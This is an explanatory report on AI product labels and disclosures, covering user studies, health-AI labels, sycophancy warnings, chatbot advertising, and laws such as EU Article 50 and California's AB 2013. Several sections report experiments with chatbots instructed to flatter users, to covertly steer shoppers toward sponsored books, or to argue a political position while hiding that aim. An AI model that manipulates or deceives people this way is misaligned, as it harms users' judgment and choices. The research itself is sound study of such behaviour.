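|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,752 | 70 | 1,934 | 85 |
| Human editor | 1,709 | 97 | 1,905 | 110 |
| AI | 2,164 | 38 | 1,768 | 87 |

*Each group had about 22,000 users. A dealer request is a request for a consultation about a car.*

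When a summary included weaknesses, the AI heading increased requests to talk to a dealer by 24% but cut purchases by almost half. There were only 38 purchases with the heading and 70 without it, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, though chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The heading made almost no difference to purchases when a summary listed only strengths.

The researchers think people saw the AI summaries as a systematic reading of many reviews, which would have made both the strengths and the weaknesses more believable. The strengths were enough to make a car worth asking about, but the weaknesses mattered more when buyers were about to spend $62,000. Purchases fell more for cars with more reviews, which supports this explanation. A general dislike of AI doesn't easily explain the pattern, because it should have reduced dealer requests and hurt the positive summaries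 too.

The presentation treats the lost sales as a cost of disclosure. They were a cost to the website, but it is less clear whether buyers lost anything. If the weaknesses were real, some people may have avoided buying a car they would have regretted. The experiment did not measure buyers' satisfaction with their purchases.

Users had to guess what the heading "AI-Generated" implied about quality, because it gave no information about how good this particular AI was. A chatbot's standing warning that it can make mistakes has the same limitation. A rating would supply that information, if someone could work out what it should include.

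### One grade for several qualities

AI systems can be good in one way and bad in another, and a single grade hides the difference. Two sample labels in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) show how much a single grade can hide. They resemble the European energy label and describe two models that identify what is in a photograph.

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
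|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Photographs identified correctly | 63% | 81% |
| Score for robustness to altered photographs | 59% | 68% |
| Energy per photograph | 0.6 watt-seconds | 1.6 watt-seconds |
| Running time | 1.3 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The model rated A gets 37% of photographs wrong, almost twice as many as the model rated C. It earns the better grade because it is faster and uses much less energy. That trade-off may suit someone sorting millions of holiday pictures, but a person who needs correct answers would be better off with the model rated C.

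The researchers showed these labels to 16 people who work with AI or are interested in it, most of them software developers, engineers or other technical staff. Many liked having a summary they could read quickly, and several thought it would help them explain a choice to customers or managers. This praise deserves some caution because the participants had volunteered for a study of AI labels, five were former colleagues of the researchers, and two of the researchers had helped develop the software that produced the labels.

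The confusion is more informative, because most of these people knew far more about AI than an ordinary shopper. One asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" The colours compare a model with other models, so green means that it does relatively well on that measure, not that it is good enough for a particular job. Several participants did not notice that the small icons were coloured until they saw the second label beside the first. One thought that "robustness" meant the model rarely makes things up, which is a problem with chatbots but not with these models. Another wanted to know how much accuracy and energy use each counted towards the grade.

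What the labels included also influenced what participants cared about. Before seeing the labels, they hardly mentioned energy when describing what they needed from AI. Afterwards they weighed it against accuracy, and one called sustainability the "central driver" of the company's strategy. The people who choose a label's contents can therefore shift buyers' attention towards a quality they had ignored and away from one the label omits.

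The software behind the labels lets users set their own weights, and participants liked this. Somebody who cares only about accuracy could set them so that the more accurate model gets the better grade. This could work well on a website, but a box in a shop has room for only one grade, and two customers with different settings could mean different models by "the A model". Fischer and colleagues also warn that companies could use the flexibility to hide an unflattering trade-off.

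Pfeuffer's traffic light combines even more qualities into one rating. A voice assistant that protects its users' recordings but often misunderstands people with strong accents might be yellow, and so might one that understands everyone but keeps recordings for years. A buyer with a strong accent and a buyer who worries about privacy should make opposite choices, but the rating wouldn't help either of them. If no product could score higher than its weakest quality, good privacy would at least not cancel out unfair treatment, but buyers still wouldn't know which quality was weak. Separate ratings for all seven requirements would tell them, but would also make products harder to compare, since French shoppers ranked foods less accurately when labels listed each nutrient. A compromise would be to print the grade with the main reason for it, such as "yellow: keeps recordings for two years".

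Nobody has worked out how to calculate the grade. Pfeuffer deliberately gave participants no thresholds or formula, and writes that objective criteria for rating a particular AI product do not yet exist. Her two studies used the same graphic, first to rate data protection alone and then to rate all seven requirements, and people responded in much the same way. She takes this as a tentative sign that such labels work whatever their exact criteria. It is also a reason for concern, because people who follow a label's colour without knowing the criteria behind it will follow it even when it is wrong.

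The studies of seals have the same problem, since they all count higher trust as a success, but higher trust benefits buyers only if the product deserves it. Of these experiments, only the market run by Erlei and colleagues let people act on favourable information about bad products. When nine in ten systems were bad, three in four of those that displayed high accuracy were also bad. Participants knew how often a bad system would display a high figure, which a shopper would not know about a real label, but the figures still did not reliably help them.

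## What users of AI tools want to be told, and what notices during use achieve

People choosing an AI chatbot rarely see a rating, so they look for other signs that it is safe. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used AI tools, 18 of them daily. The researchers recruited them without mentioning privacy or security, and first asked how they had chosen their tools. Later, 20 of the 21 sketched how a tool should show users what it does with data.

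### How people choose a chatbot

Popularity influenced the choice of tool for 14 of the 21 users, fit with their needs for 12, and price for seven. Seven brought up privacy or security unprompted, but ten said they could not find usable information about either when choosing. Ten of the 14 who went by popularity took it as a sign that a tool was safe. One reasoned that tools like ChatGPT were "big enough that I feel fairly safe using it", because any problem would affect everybody else too.

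Popularity is weak evidence of how a company handles data, because users cannot see who reads their conversations. One woman cut back on ChatGPT and stopped logging in only after she heard that other people's chats had appeared on Google.

Doubts like hers affected what people used the tools for. Ten felt uneasy using them for sensitive matters, such as legal problems or unpublished scripts. Fifteen had consulted official documents, but 13 had only skimmed the text and the other two had asked an AI tool to summarise it. Eight doubted that the available information was true. One man worried that he could not check whether ChatGPT had followed an instruction not to remember a session.

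When Cao and colleagues asked what information was missing, nine people wanted to know who could get their data, including other companies, other AI models and other users. Five wanted to know what a tool stores, trains on or infers about them, such as their income or politics. Four wanted independent evaluations, and one suggested combining government and private certification, as with organic food. A label might also have to correct false beliefs. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which users assumed that ChatGPT complied with American health privacy law, or that opting out of training removed what a model had already learned.

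Before adopting a tool, they wanted a short summary that would let them compare it with others. Afterwards they wanted finer controls, such as permissions that apply to a single session. This makes sense for a chatbot, because a summary at sign-up can describe the company's practices, but the risk depends on what the person types later. The same person may ask about a recipe in one session and a lawsuit in the next.

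These are the stated wishes of a small group of frequent users. All 20 sketches included something fixed on the screen, such as a label, but the researchers had asked for sketches of an interface. The sketches therefore cannot show whether people would look for a label on their own.

### The "AI Nutrition Facts" label

AI developers already publish model cards, technical documents that describe a model's uses, tests and limits. They suit engineers and auditors better than ordinary users, partly because of their vocabulary. They also can't cover how long conversations are kept or who may read them, because one model can power hundreds of products and each seller decides these things for itself.

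"AI Nutrition Facts" is a label for a product or feature. Twilio, a company that helps businesses automate messages to their customers, launched it in August 2023, according to Axios' *"Nutrition labels" aim to boost trust in AI* (2023). Kat McCormick Sweeney, who led the project, says in IMD's *AI nutrition labels* (2025) that model cards "still felt suited to technical audiences". The label for Twilio's own support chatbot, Console Assistant, includes these rows:

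| Row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4.1, through Microsoft's Azure service |
| Base model trained with customer data | No |
| Customer data shared with model vendor | No, with a note that the vendor receives data for processing only |
| Data retention | 30 days |
| Human in the loop | Yes, because customers can review answers and contact human support |
| Guardrails | Yes, against misuse and attempts to manipulate the chatbot |

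*Selected entries from the label that Twilio publishes for Console Assistant.*

The label answers several questions that Cao's interviewees asked, and is short enough to read in a minute. But two entries could mislead anyone who reads only the "yes" or "no". The "No" for data sharing depends on a narrow definition of sharing, much like Google's exemption for service providers, because the vendor receives customer data. "Human in the loop" usually suggests that somebody at the company checks the output, but here the human may be the customer. The label also doesn't include how often the chatbot's answers are correct, although eight of Cao's interviewees named accuracy or credibility as a reason to keep using a tool.

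Other Twilio labels show a level on a four-step "privacy ladder". According to Twilio, a Level 1 model uses one customer's data only for that customer and without personal information, while a Level 4 model learns from several customers' data, including personal information. The ladder adds a simple grade to a descriptive label, but Console Assistant's entry is "N/A".

Cao and colleagues count Twilio's label among the few aimed at general users, but the company designed it for the businesses that buy its services. Twilio also requires a label before a product that uses generative AI can move beyond the pilot stage. This requirement could improve a product even if no customer reads the label, because someone has to decide how long to keep data before filling in the row on data retention. Twilio also offers a free online tool that any company can use to make its own version. Companies write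 these labels themselves and may mean different things by the same words.

### What patients want to know about health AI

Two studies tested which facts should go on labels for medical AI. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) surveyed 340 American patients, asking them to imagine that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The patients compared 16 pairs of labels for imaginary devices of this kind, choosing which device they would trust more and which they would rather use. In a separate experiment, they rated four labels one at a time.

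| Difference between the labels | Trusted the device more | Preferred to use it | Odds of greater intention to use it, label seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, or no information | +19 points | +13 points | 1.7 times as high |
| High accuracy, or low | +17 | +15 | 1.6 times |
| A doctor or other professional checks the results, or no information | +16 | +18 | 1.5 times |
| Better than usual care, or no information | +14 | +16 | No reliable change |
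| Data sharing by opting in, or unless the patient opts out | +9 | +11 | No reliable change |
| Endorsement by medical experts, or no information | +7 | +9 | No reliable change |
| External validation, or internal | +3 | +4 | No reliable change |
| Proactive safety audits, or reactive ones | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |

*Results from the two experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The middle columns show changes in the probability of choosing a device, in percentage points.*

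Two of the three strongest items tell patients that somebody qualified has checked the device or its results. Details of how the company audits its own product made no difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such procedures were too abstract, or that both versions sounded reassuring. People in the Carnegie Mellon survey of connected devices reacted similarly to audits, and some assumed every product had passed one.

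The ranking depends partly on what the researchers chose to compare. The row on approval compares good news with no information, while the row on data sharing compares two ordinary policies. Patients might have reacted far more strongly to a company that sold their heart data, so the weak result for privacy does not mean that they would accept any data-sharing policy.

The items also affected some groups more than others. A statement that a professional checks the results raised the probability of choosing a device by 30 points among people aged 55 or over and by 13 or 14 points among younger people. It also mattered more to people unfamiliar with AI (25 points) than to those who knew it well (10 points). High accuracy raised the probability by 21 points among people who were good at reading health information and by eight among those who were not. Regulatory approval raised it by 20 and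 six points in the same two groups. The facts that a regulator would most naturally print may therefore be least useful to patients who struggle with medical information.

In about 84% of the ratings, participants described the labels as easy to understand, but the researchers did not test whether people understood them. In Kelley's 2010 study, even readers of the format that produced the most mistakes felt confident. About 78% of Zhu's participants also had at least a bachelor's degree.

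The other study, *Building Trust* (2026), gave people much more time to think. It reports five online meetings in 2024 with 159 Michigan residents, including people from a Detroit public housing community, Middle Eastern and North African communities, and rural areas. Participants received a booklet two weeks ahead, then spent five and a half hours hearing from experts and discussing health AI in small groups. At the end, each had 21 points to divide among ten facts that a label might include.

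How a tool protects privacy ranked first with 500 points, followed by whether it works for all patients regardless of race, sex, age or disability (439), whether it meets standards for safety and effectiveness (432), how doctors would use it in the person's care (422), and whether it improves health (410). An even split would have given each fact about 334 points, so these preferences were fairly mild, and many people found it hard to leave anything out.

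Participants might have ranked safety higher if they had not assumed that somebody checks AI tools thoroughly before doctors use them, which does not always happen. A label based on people's stated priorities may therefore leave out facts that people wrongly take for granted.

Privacy came first in Michigan but had a modest effect on the choices of Zhu's patients. The two studies measured different things. Participants in Michigan said what they wanted to know after a day of discussing the ethics of AI, while Zhu's patients chose between devices that differed in several ways at once. The Michigan researchers had also deliberately recruited many people from communities with experience of discrimination, which may have made participants more wary of how others would use their data. A label could reflect both results by putting approval, accuracy and a doctor's role at the top, with a short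 statement of who receives the data.

One participant in Michigan wanted the label to appear "everywhere", including the waiting room, and others suggested emails and text messages that patients could read before and after an appointment. A label that appears only in a hospital's online portal would not reach patients who never log in.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

A label that users see before signing up cannot respond to what happens in a conversation. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong, develops during the conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people each exchanged eight messages with a chatbot about a real conflict with someone they knew. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as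 reasonable and justified.

One group saw no notice. The other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout:

- The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery warning identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The harm warning repeated the flattery warning and added that such behaviour can damage people's relationships and wellbeing.

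| Outcome | Basic banner | Flattery warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No reliable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | No reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No reliable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.05 (could be chance) | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
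| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

*Differences from people who saw no notice, in standard deviations, from the results of Ibrahim and colleagues. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.*

The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but did not reliably make them less sure they had been right or more willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

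The contrast between people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them is less sharp than it sounds, because all the effects are small. The harm warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been right by 0.09. Only the first result is statistically reliable, but the margin of error for the second allows a reduction of up to 0.20. The evidence is firmer for apologies and other repairs. The warning's effect on these was almost certainly smaller than 0.15, the smallest effect that the researchers had decided would matter.

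The experiment also had no group with a chatbot that disagreed with people, so it cannot show what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed. Earlier experiments that compared the two kinds of chatbot found that the flattering kind made people less willing to repair a conflict. The experiment with warnings provides no evidence that a banner would cancel this effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations. The warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt, so the flattery may work through those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. Finally, a warning may make people think they understand the system and so trust their own judgment of its advice too much. The researchers did not test these explanations against one another.

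### "Sponsored" labels in a shopping chatbot

A company whose chatbot earns money from recommendations has a motive to steer people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so these were on average no better or worse than the others.

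| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
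| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

*Results from Salvi and colleagues. The detection score is the average share of the books people identified as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.*

Talking to a chatbot by itself made little difference to how many shoppers chose a sponsored book, but the share more than doubled when the chatbot tried to persuade them. More than half still chose a sponsored book when a warning told them in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and a label marked each promoted product.

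The drop of 5.7 points after the warning could be due to chance. Judging from the reported margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of one point. The researchers also tested the labelled version two or three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits. Even a 12-point drop would leave nearly half of the shoppers choosing sponsored books, compared with a fifth if they chose at random.

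The detection score seems surprisingly low for people who saw labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed that a book was sponsored but didn't connect this to the chatbot's advice. When the researchers later explained the experiment and offered a second chance to swap the book for a dollar, the share who kept their book fell by five percentage points. It fell just as much in the group that had seen the labels, so they seem to have learned something new from the explanation.

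It is less clear that shoppers lost anything. Before the explanation, about a third of each group preferred their book to the dollar, whether or not a chatbot had steered them. But real retailers would not choose sponsored products at random. They would have most reason to promote whatever earned them the most, and the products might cost far more than a book.

Labels may suit adverts that are separate from the chatbot's answer. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, inserted adverts into 258 chatbot answers without changing the rest of the text, and asked people to compare different positions. When a marker identified the advert as sponsored, people's preferences shifted towards placing it at the end. This result shows what people like to read, but it doesn't show what influences them. Still, readers can skip a marked paragraph at the end of an answer, which they can't do when persuasion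 runs through all of it.

### Why knowing may not be enough

In the book experiment, each of the chatbot's searches returned five books, one of them sponsored. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. A shopper who sees the "Sponsored" label and ignores the praise for that book would still be relying on the chatbot's descriptions of the other four, and the label does not tell them what those descriptions leave out.

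The chatbot can also tailor its argument to each person, while a banner shows everyone the same sentence. The chatbot often connected sponsored books to tastes the shopper had mentioned, and shoppers were more likely to choose sponsored books when it did this more. A shopper can act on the numbers in a nutrition table because the food is the same whoever reads them, but to correct for a persuasive chatbot, people would have to know which parts of its advice to discount, and by how much.

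A chatbot can also flatter a user just by agreeing with their account of a quarrel. A user who takes the warning seriously must then doubt their own account, which is harder than doubting an advertisement.

None of these experiments compared a chatbot that adapts to people with one that gives everybody the same text, so adaptation is a plausible but unproven explanation. Salvi and colleagues also observed a link between sales tactics and choices, but did not control which tactics the chatbot used. They propose remedies that do not depend on the shopper: separating recommendations from advertising, having outsiders audit a chatbot's instructions, and limiting the techniques it may use. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly recommend changing the flattering chatbot, for example by having it present other points of view or ask questions before taking a side.

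### Disclosing a chatbot's instructions

One kind of notice did substantially reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. They measured participants' support for the policy before and after the discussion on a 0-to-100 scale.

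Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. The chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it could not change its approach in response.

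Almost 98% of people remembered the AI label, so it did not fail because they missed it. But even without the label, 98% to 99% knew that they were talking to an AI, so it added almost no new information. The basic banner in the sycophancy experiment probably added almost none either. The card did give people new information, and they later reported more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

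This result appears to conflict with the shopping experiment, where people also knew that the chatbot would promote certain products. One possible explanation is that the shoppers received a general warning and not the instructions themselves. Another is that people who distrusted the political chatbot could return to the opinion they already held, while shoppers had no earlier choice to return to and still had to pick from the books the chatbot had described. This second explanation is untested, but it suggests that disclosing a motive will help least where people depend on the system to learn what their options are.

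The wording of the sycophancy warning may also have weakened it. The banner stated that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong, although the researchers had instructed it to side with users. Nobody has tested a banner that quotes that instruction.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card as a whole, so the order to conceal the goal may have caused much of the reaction. A campaign whose instructions contain no such order might lose less influence by publishing them. The effect could also fade as people get used to such cards. A company that wants to persuade people secretly will not disclose this, so this kind of notice depends on someone who can check the real instructions.

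### Notices that come with an alternative

An energy grade changed behaviour much more than the warnings did. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people in Britain chose between two versions of a fictional chatbot, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. When only the stars appeared, 4.7% chose the three-star version. When the researchers added energy grades in the style of the European label, F for the five-star version and B for the three-star one, 39.3% chose the more efficient version. The grades had the strongest effect on people who cared about the environment.

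These people saw the grade while they were choosing, with a free alternative one click away, much as Egelman's shoppers saw privacy ratings before they opened a shop's page. Neither chatbot tried to talk them out of the efficient option. The 39.3% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the screen showed little besides the stars and the grades.

The grades also had an unintended effect on satisfaction. People who chose the efficient version gave it a median satisfaction score of 5.33, against 6.00 for the five-star version, and rated its quality lower, even though both versions ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Klesel and Messer attribute the difference to expectations, as in the placebo effect. The efficient version's three stars are a more likely cause than its B for energy. However, people chose their own version, so those who picked the efficient one may have been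 harder to please.

If expectations were the cause, the wrong grade on an AI product could mislead buyers when they choose it and also change how good it seems while they use it, which would make the mistake harder to notice. The researchers found no sign that people who chose the efficient version then used it more, but their test was too weak to detect a modest increase.

Privacy notices can also offer people an alternative when they are making a decision. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a panel that appears when someone tries to send a chatbot a message containing sensitive details. The panel highlights the details, offers to anonymise them, and links to the chatbot's privacy settings and answers to common questions. The person can still send the message anyway. Because the notice responds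 to what the person has just typed, it avoids the main weakness of a summary at sign-up.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports how ten people worked with and without such a panel. Without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about sensitive information and shared most of what was in their task materials. With it, all ten learned before the chatbot received their messages that the messages contained sensitive information. Four removed some of it themselves before pressing send, and five tried to send everything but the panel stopped them.

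The panel could not recognise every kind of sensitive detail, and only one person tried to find what it might miss. Four others noticed details it had missed, including a bank account number, or suspected there were more, but did nothing to protect them.

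## Laws that require disclosure about AI, and who checks it

In the chatbot experiments, a plain statement that the user was talking to an AI changed almost nothing, because nearly everyone already knew. European law now requires exactly that statement, unless the fact is obvious. It is one of three duties that people often confuse:

- An interaction notice tells people that they are dealing with an AI and not a person.
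- A content mark identifies a picture, recording or text as AI-generated.
- A product description gives facts about the AI in a product, such as its purpose, its error rate or the data its developer trained it on.

Only a product description gives shoppers something to compare, since two rival chatbots could carry identical interaction notices.

### The European notices

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires notices that tell people they are interacting with an AI system and marks that identify AI-generated content. It divides these duties between providers, which put AI systems on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use those systems professionally. The European Commission's *Article 50* page reproduces the official text with the July 2026 amendments.

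| Duty under Article 50 | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
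| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no editor has taken responsibility for | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Describe the AI in a product to buyers | Nobody | No such duty |

The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the later date for older systems. That date passed three days ago, so all of Article 50 now applies. The amendment also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Those rules will require providers to give instructions that include accuracy figures to deployers, such as employers, but not to job applicants.

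The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that an interaction notice only has to make clear that the other party is artificial. Providers can use a banner, a greeting or a spoken sentence, and the Commission recommends standard labels but does not require them. A technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs" is not enough by itself, and neither is a general remark that a website's services use AI.

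Products need the notice only if they converse with people, regardless of how much AI they contain. Chatbots, voice assistants and robotic pets need one, while recommendation systems, spam filters and access controls that recognise faces do not. A door lock could therefore use AI to decide who enters a house without its maker having to mention AI under this article. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should also disclose whom they are acting for. This is more useful to the person dealing with an agent than knowing that it is artificial.

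Nor is the notice a seal. A system can comply with Article 50 and still break other parts of the Act.

National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that authorities in different countries may interpret the article differently. A voluntary code of practice gives companies an approved way to mark and label content, but it does not cover the notice telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. Inspectors can check that notice by opening the product.

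### Scattered duties to describe a product

The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for standard AI disclosures to users, as Cao and colleagues point out, and state laws have focused on how companies manage risk internally. Some narrower disclosure requirements do exist, and the most detailed one concerns software for doctors.

HTI-1, a rule the federal health department completed in December 2023, applies to certified health record systems. Since January 2025, the makers of these systems have had to let clinical users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The facts include the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the developer checked its fairness, and how well it performed in tests. This amounts to a legally required model card for clinicians rather than patients. In December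 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in its certification rules, so its future was uncertain at the start of 2026.

Singapore, which already grades connected devices, announced a plan in July 2024 for developers of generative AI apps to tell users about an app's data, test results and remaining risks. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, compared it to the leaflet in a box of medicine. In May 2025 the government published a draft testing kit for developers, covering made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to manipulation. Any trustworthy label would need tests like these, but the kit is guidance for developers and gives users no information.

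App stores have taken smaller steps. In November 2025 Apple began requiring apps to disclose when they will share personal data with another company's AI, and to get permission first. This notice appears inside the app, so it does not help people compare apps in the store. Steam, a large store for computer games, comes closer to a product description. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has required developers to declare how a game uses AI, and Valve shows much of this information on the game's page. The form separates material made with AI during development from material that the game generates during play. But developers describe their use of AI in their own words, so declarations can be hard to compare.

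California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. If users could mistake a chatbot for a person, its operator must tell them it is an AI. Operators must also give a warning, the same for every product, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

### California's training-data summaries

A second California law, AB 2013, covers far more products. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, has had to publish a summary of the data used to develop it. The requirement covers systems released since 2022 and applies again after every substantial update.

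California's law lists 12 topics for disclosure about training data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). They include where the data came from, how much there is, when the developer collected it, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

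Legislators justified the bill partly by arguing that shoppers needed to know what had gone into a product to make informed purchases. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the text weakened as it moved through the legislature. Opponents argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and that key terms were vague. "A description" of the data became "a high-level summary", and developers could give ranges instead of exact amounts.

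The first summaries were correspondingly thin. Shen and colleagues looked at what three large developers had posted when the law took effect:

- OpenAI described broad sources, such as public data, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data.
- Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to phones to YouTube. It acknowledged that datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information.
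- Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic in the law.

Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three companies' summaries is specific enough to protect anybody's privacy or copyright. Three companies are a small sample, and the summaries were new, so this finding doesn't measure compliance across the industry. But the summaries show a basic problem for a consumer label, since someone choosing between two Google products would find the same statement for both.

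xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give away trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for the company while the case continues. As the law firm Jones Walker stresses, he did not rule that the law is constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The duty remains in force, and Popular AI reports that xAI has posted a summary too.

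The dispute matters for any compulsory AI label in the United States. California regards the summaries as factual product information, which a state can require fairly easily. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. The appeals court's ruling may affect how judges treat other AI disclosure laws, according to Lawfare. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. A short list of measurable facts would be easier to defend on that point than 12 open-ended topics.

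### From purpose to content

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that can make a disclosure law fail. The first is between what legislators want to achieve and what they ask companies to publish.

AB 2013 entitles people to learn whether a model's training datasets include personal information. For a model trained on much of the public web, the answer will nearly always be yes. A person who wants to know whether the datasets include her own data would need a way to search them for her name, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to offer such a search. An author who wants to know whether the datasets include a particular book has the same problem.

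Training data disclosures are less useful for judging bias. Developers can give more weight to examples from under-represented groups during training, so a model can treat people fairly even if its data did not represent them well. Balanced data also doesn't guarantee a fair model. A buyer with a strong accent would learn more from a voice assistant's error rate for that accent than from any description of the recordings used to train it.

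### What happened to food labels

The second gap is between the duty to disclose and its enforcement. Shen and colleagues use the American history of the nutrition table as a warning, although advocates of AI labels often cite the table as proof that disclosure works.

Two federal agencies share most of the responsibility for food labels, under half a dozen laws and with different definitions. A third regulates advertising. In 1994 one of the two label agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sampled products at random and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both food-label agencies later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

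The 48% figure covers only two vitamins, so it does not show that half of all calorie counts were wrong. Agencies also use warnings and recalls, so a lack of injunctions does not prove a lack of enforcement. But an agency that no longer takes random samples cannot know how often labels are false. The evidence suggests that the accuracy of food labels depends less on government checks than people assume.

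Private lawsuits provide only some of the enforcement. American consumers have no federal right to sue over a false food label, though competitors do. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the juice company POM Wonderful could sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate and blueberry juice, but a jury rejected POM's claim two years later. Shen and colleagues mention signs of stricter enforcement in Mexico.

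AI disclosures are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice but few government agencies have the staff to investigate a training dataset. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. It would probably be enforced through California's general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private parties would have to show that they lost money because a developer failed to disclose something, and they could not collect the penalties. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor the summaries that developers publish, though.

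An honest disclosure can also cost a developer more than saying nothing. If a company admits to using copyrighted books, it gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit in which it could lose far more than $2,500. It therefore makes sense for developers to word disclosures vaguely unless a regulator is prepared to reject them.

### From disclosure to effect

The third gap is that even an accurate, well-policed disclosure may change nothing. People have to understand the information, have an alternative to choose, and put enough pressure on companies to make them behave better. Finding an alternative is especially difficult when the disclosure is about training data. If every capable chatbot learned from the same copyrighted web pages, a shopper who objects to this has no other capable chatbot to choose.

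Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After American law made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, so people with the allergy had fewer foods to choose from. Shen and colleagues attribute the increase to companies being less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than for declaring too little. A developer can similarly state that its data "may include" personal information, which is safe for the company whatever the data contains but doesn't tell readers whether personal information is present.

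### What an outsider can check

Outside tests caught many false app labels, but only some claims about AI products are open to such tests.

| Claim | Can an outsider test it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies itself as an AI | Yes, by starting a conversation | The developer can change the notice later |
| The product makes few errors | Yes, with questions whose answers are known | The result holds for one version and for similar questions |
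| The app sends no data to advertisers | Partly, by recording its network traffic | The company's own servers could pass the data on |
| The developer trained the model on a particular text | Sometimes, if the model reproduces the text | A failure to reproduce it proves little |
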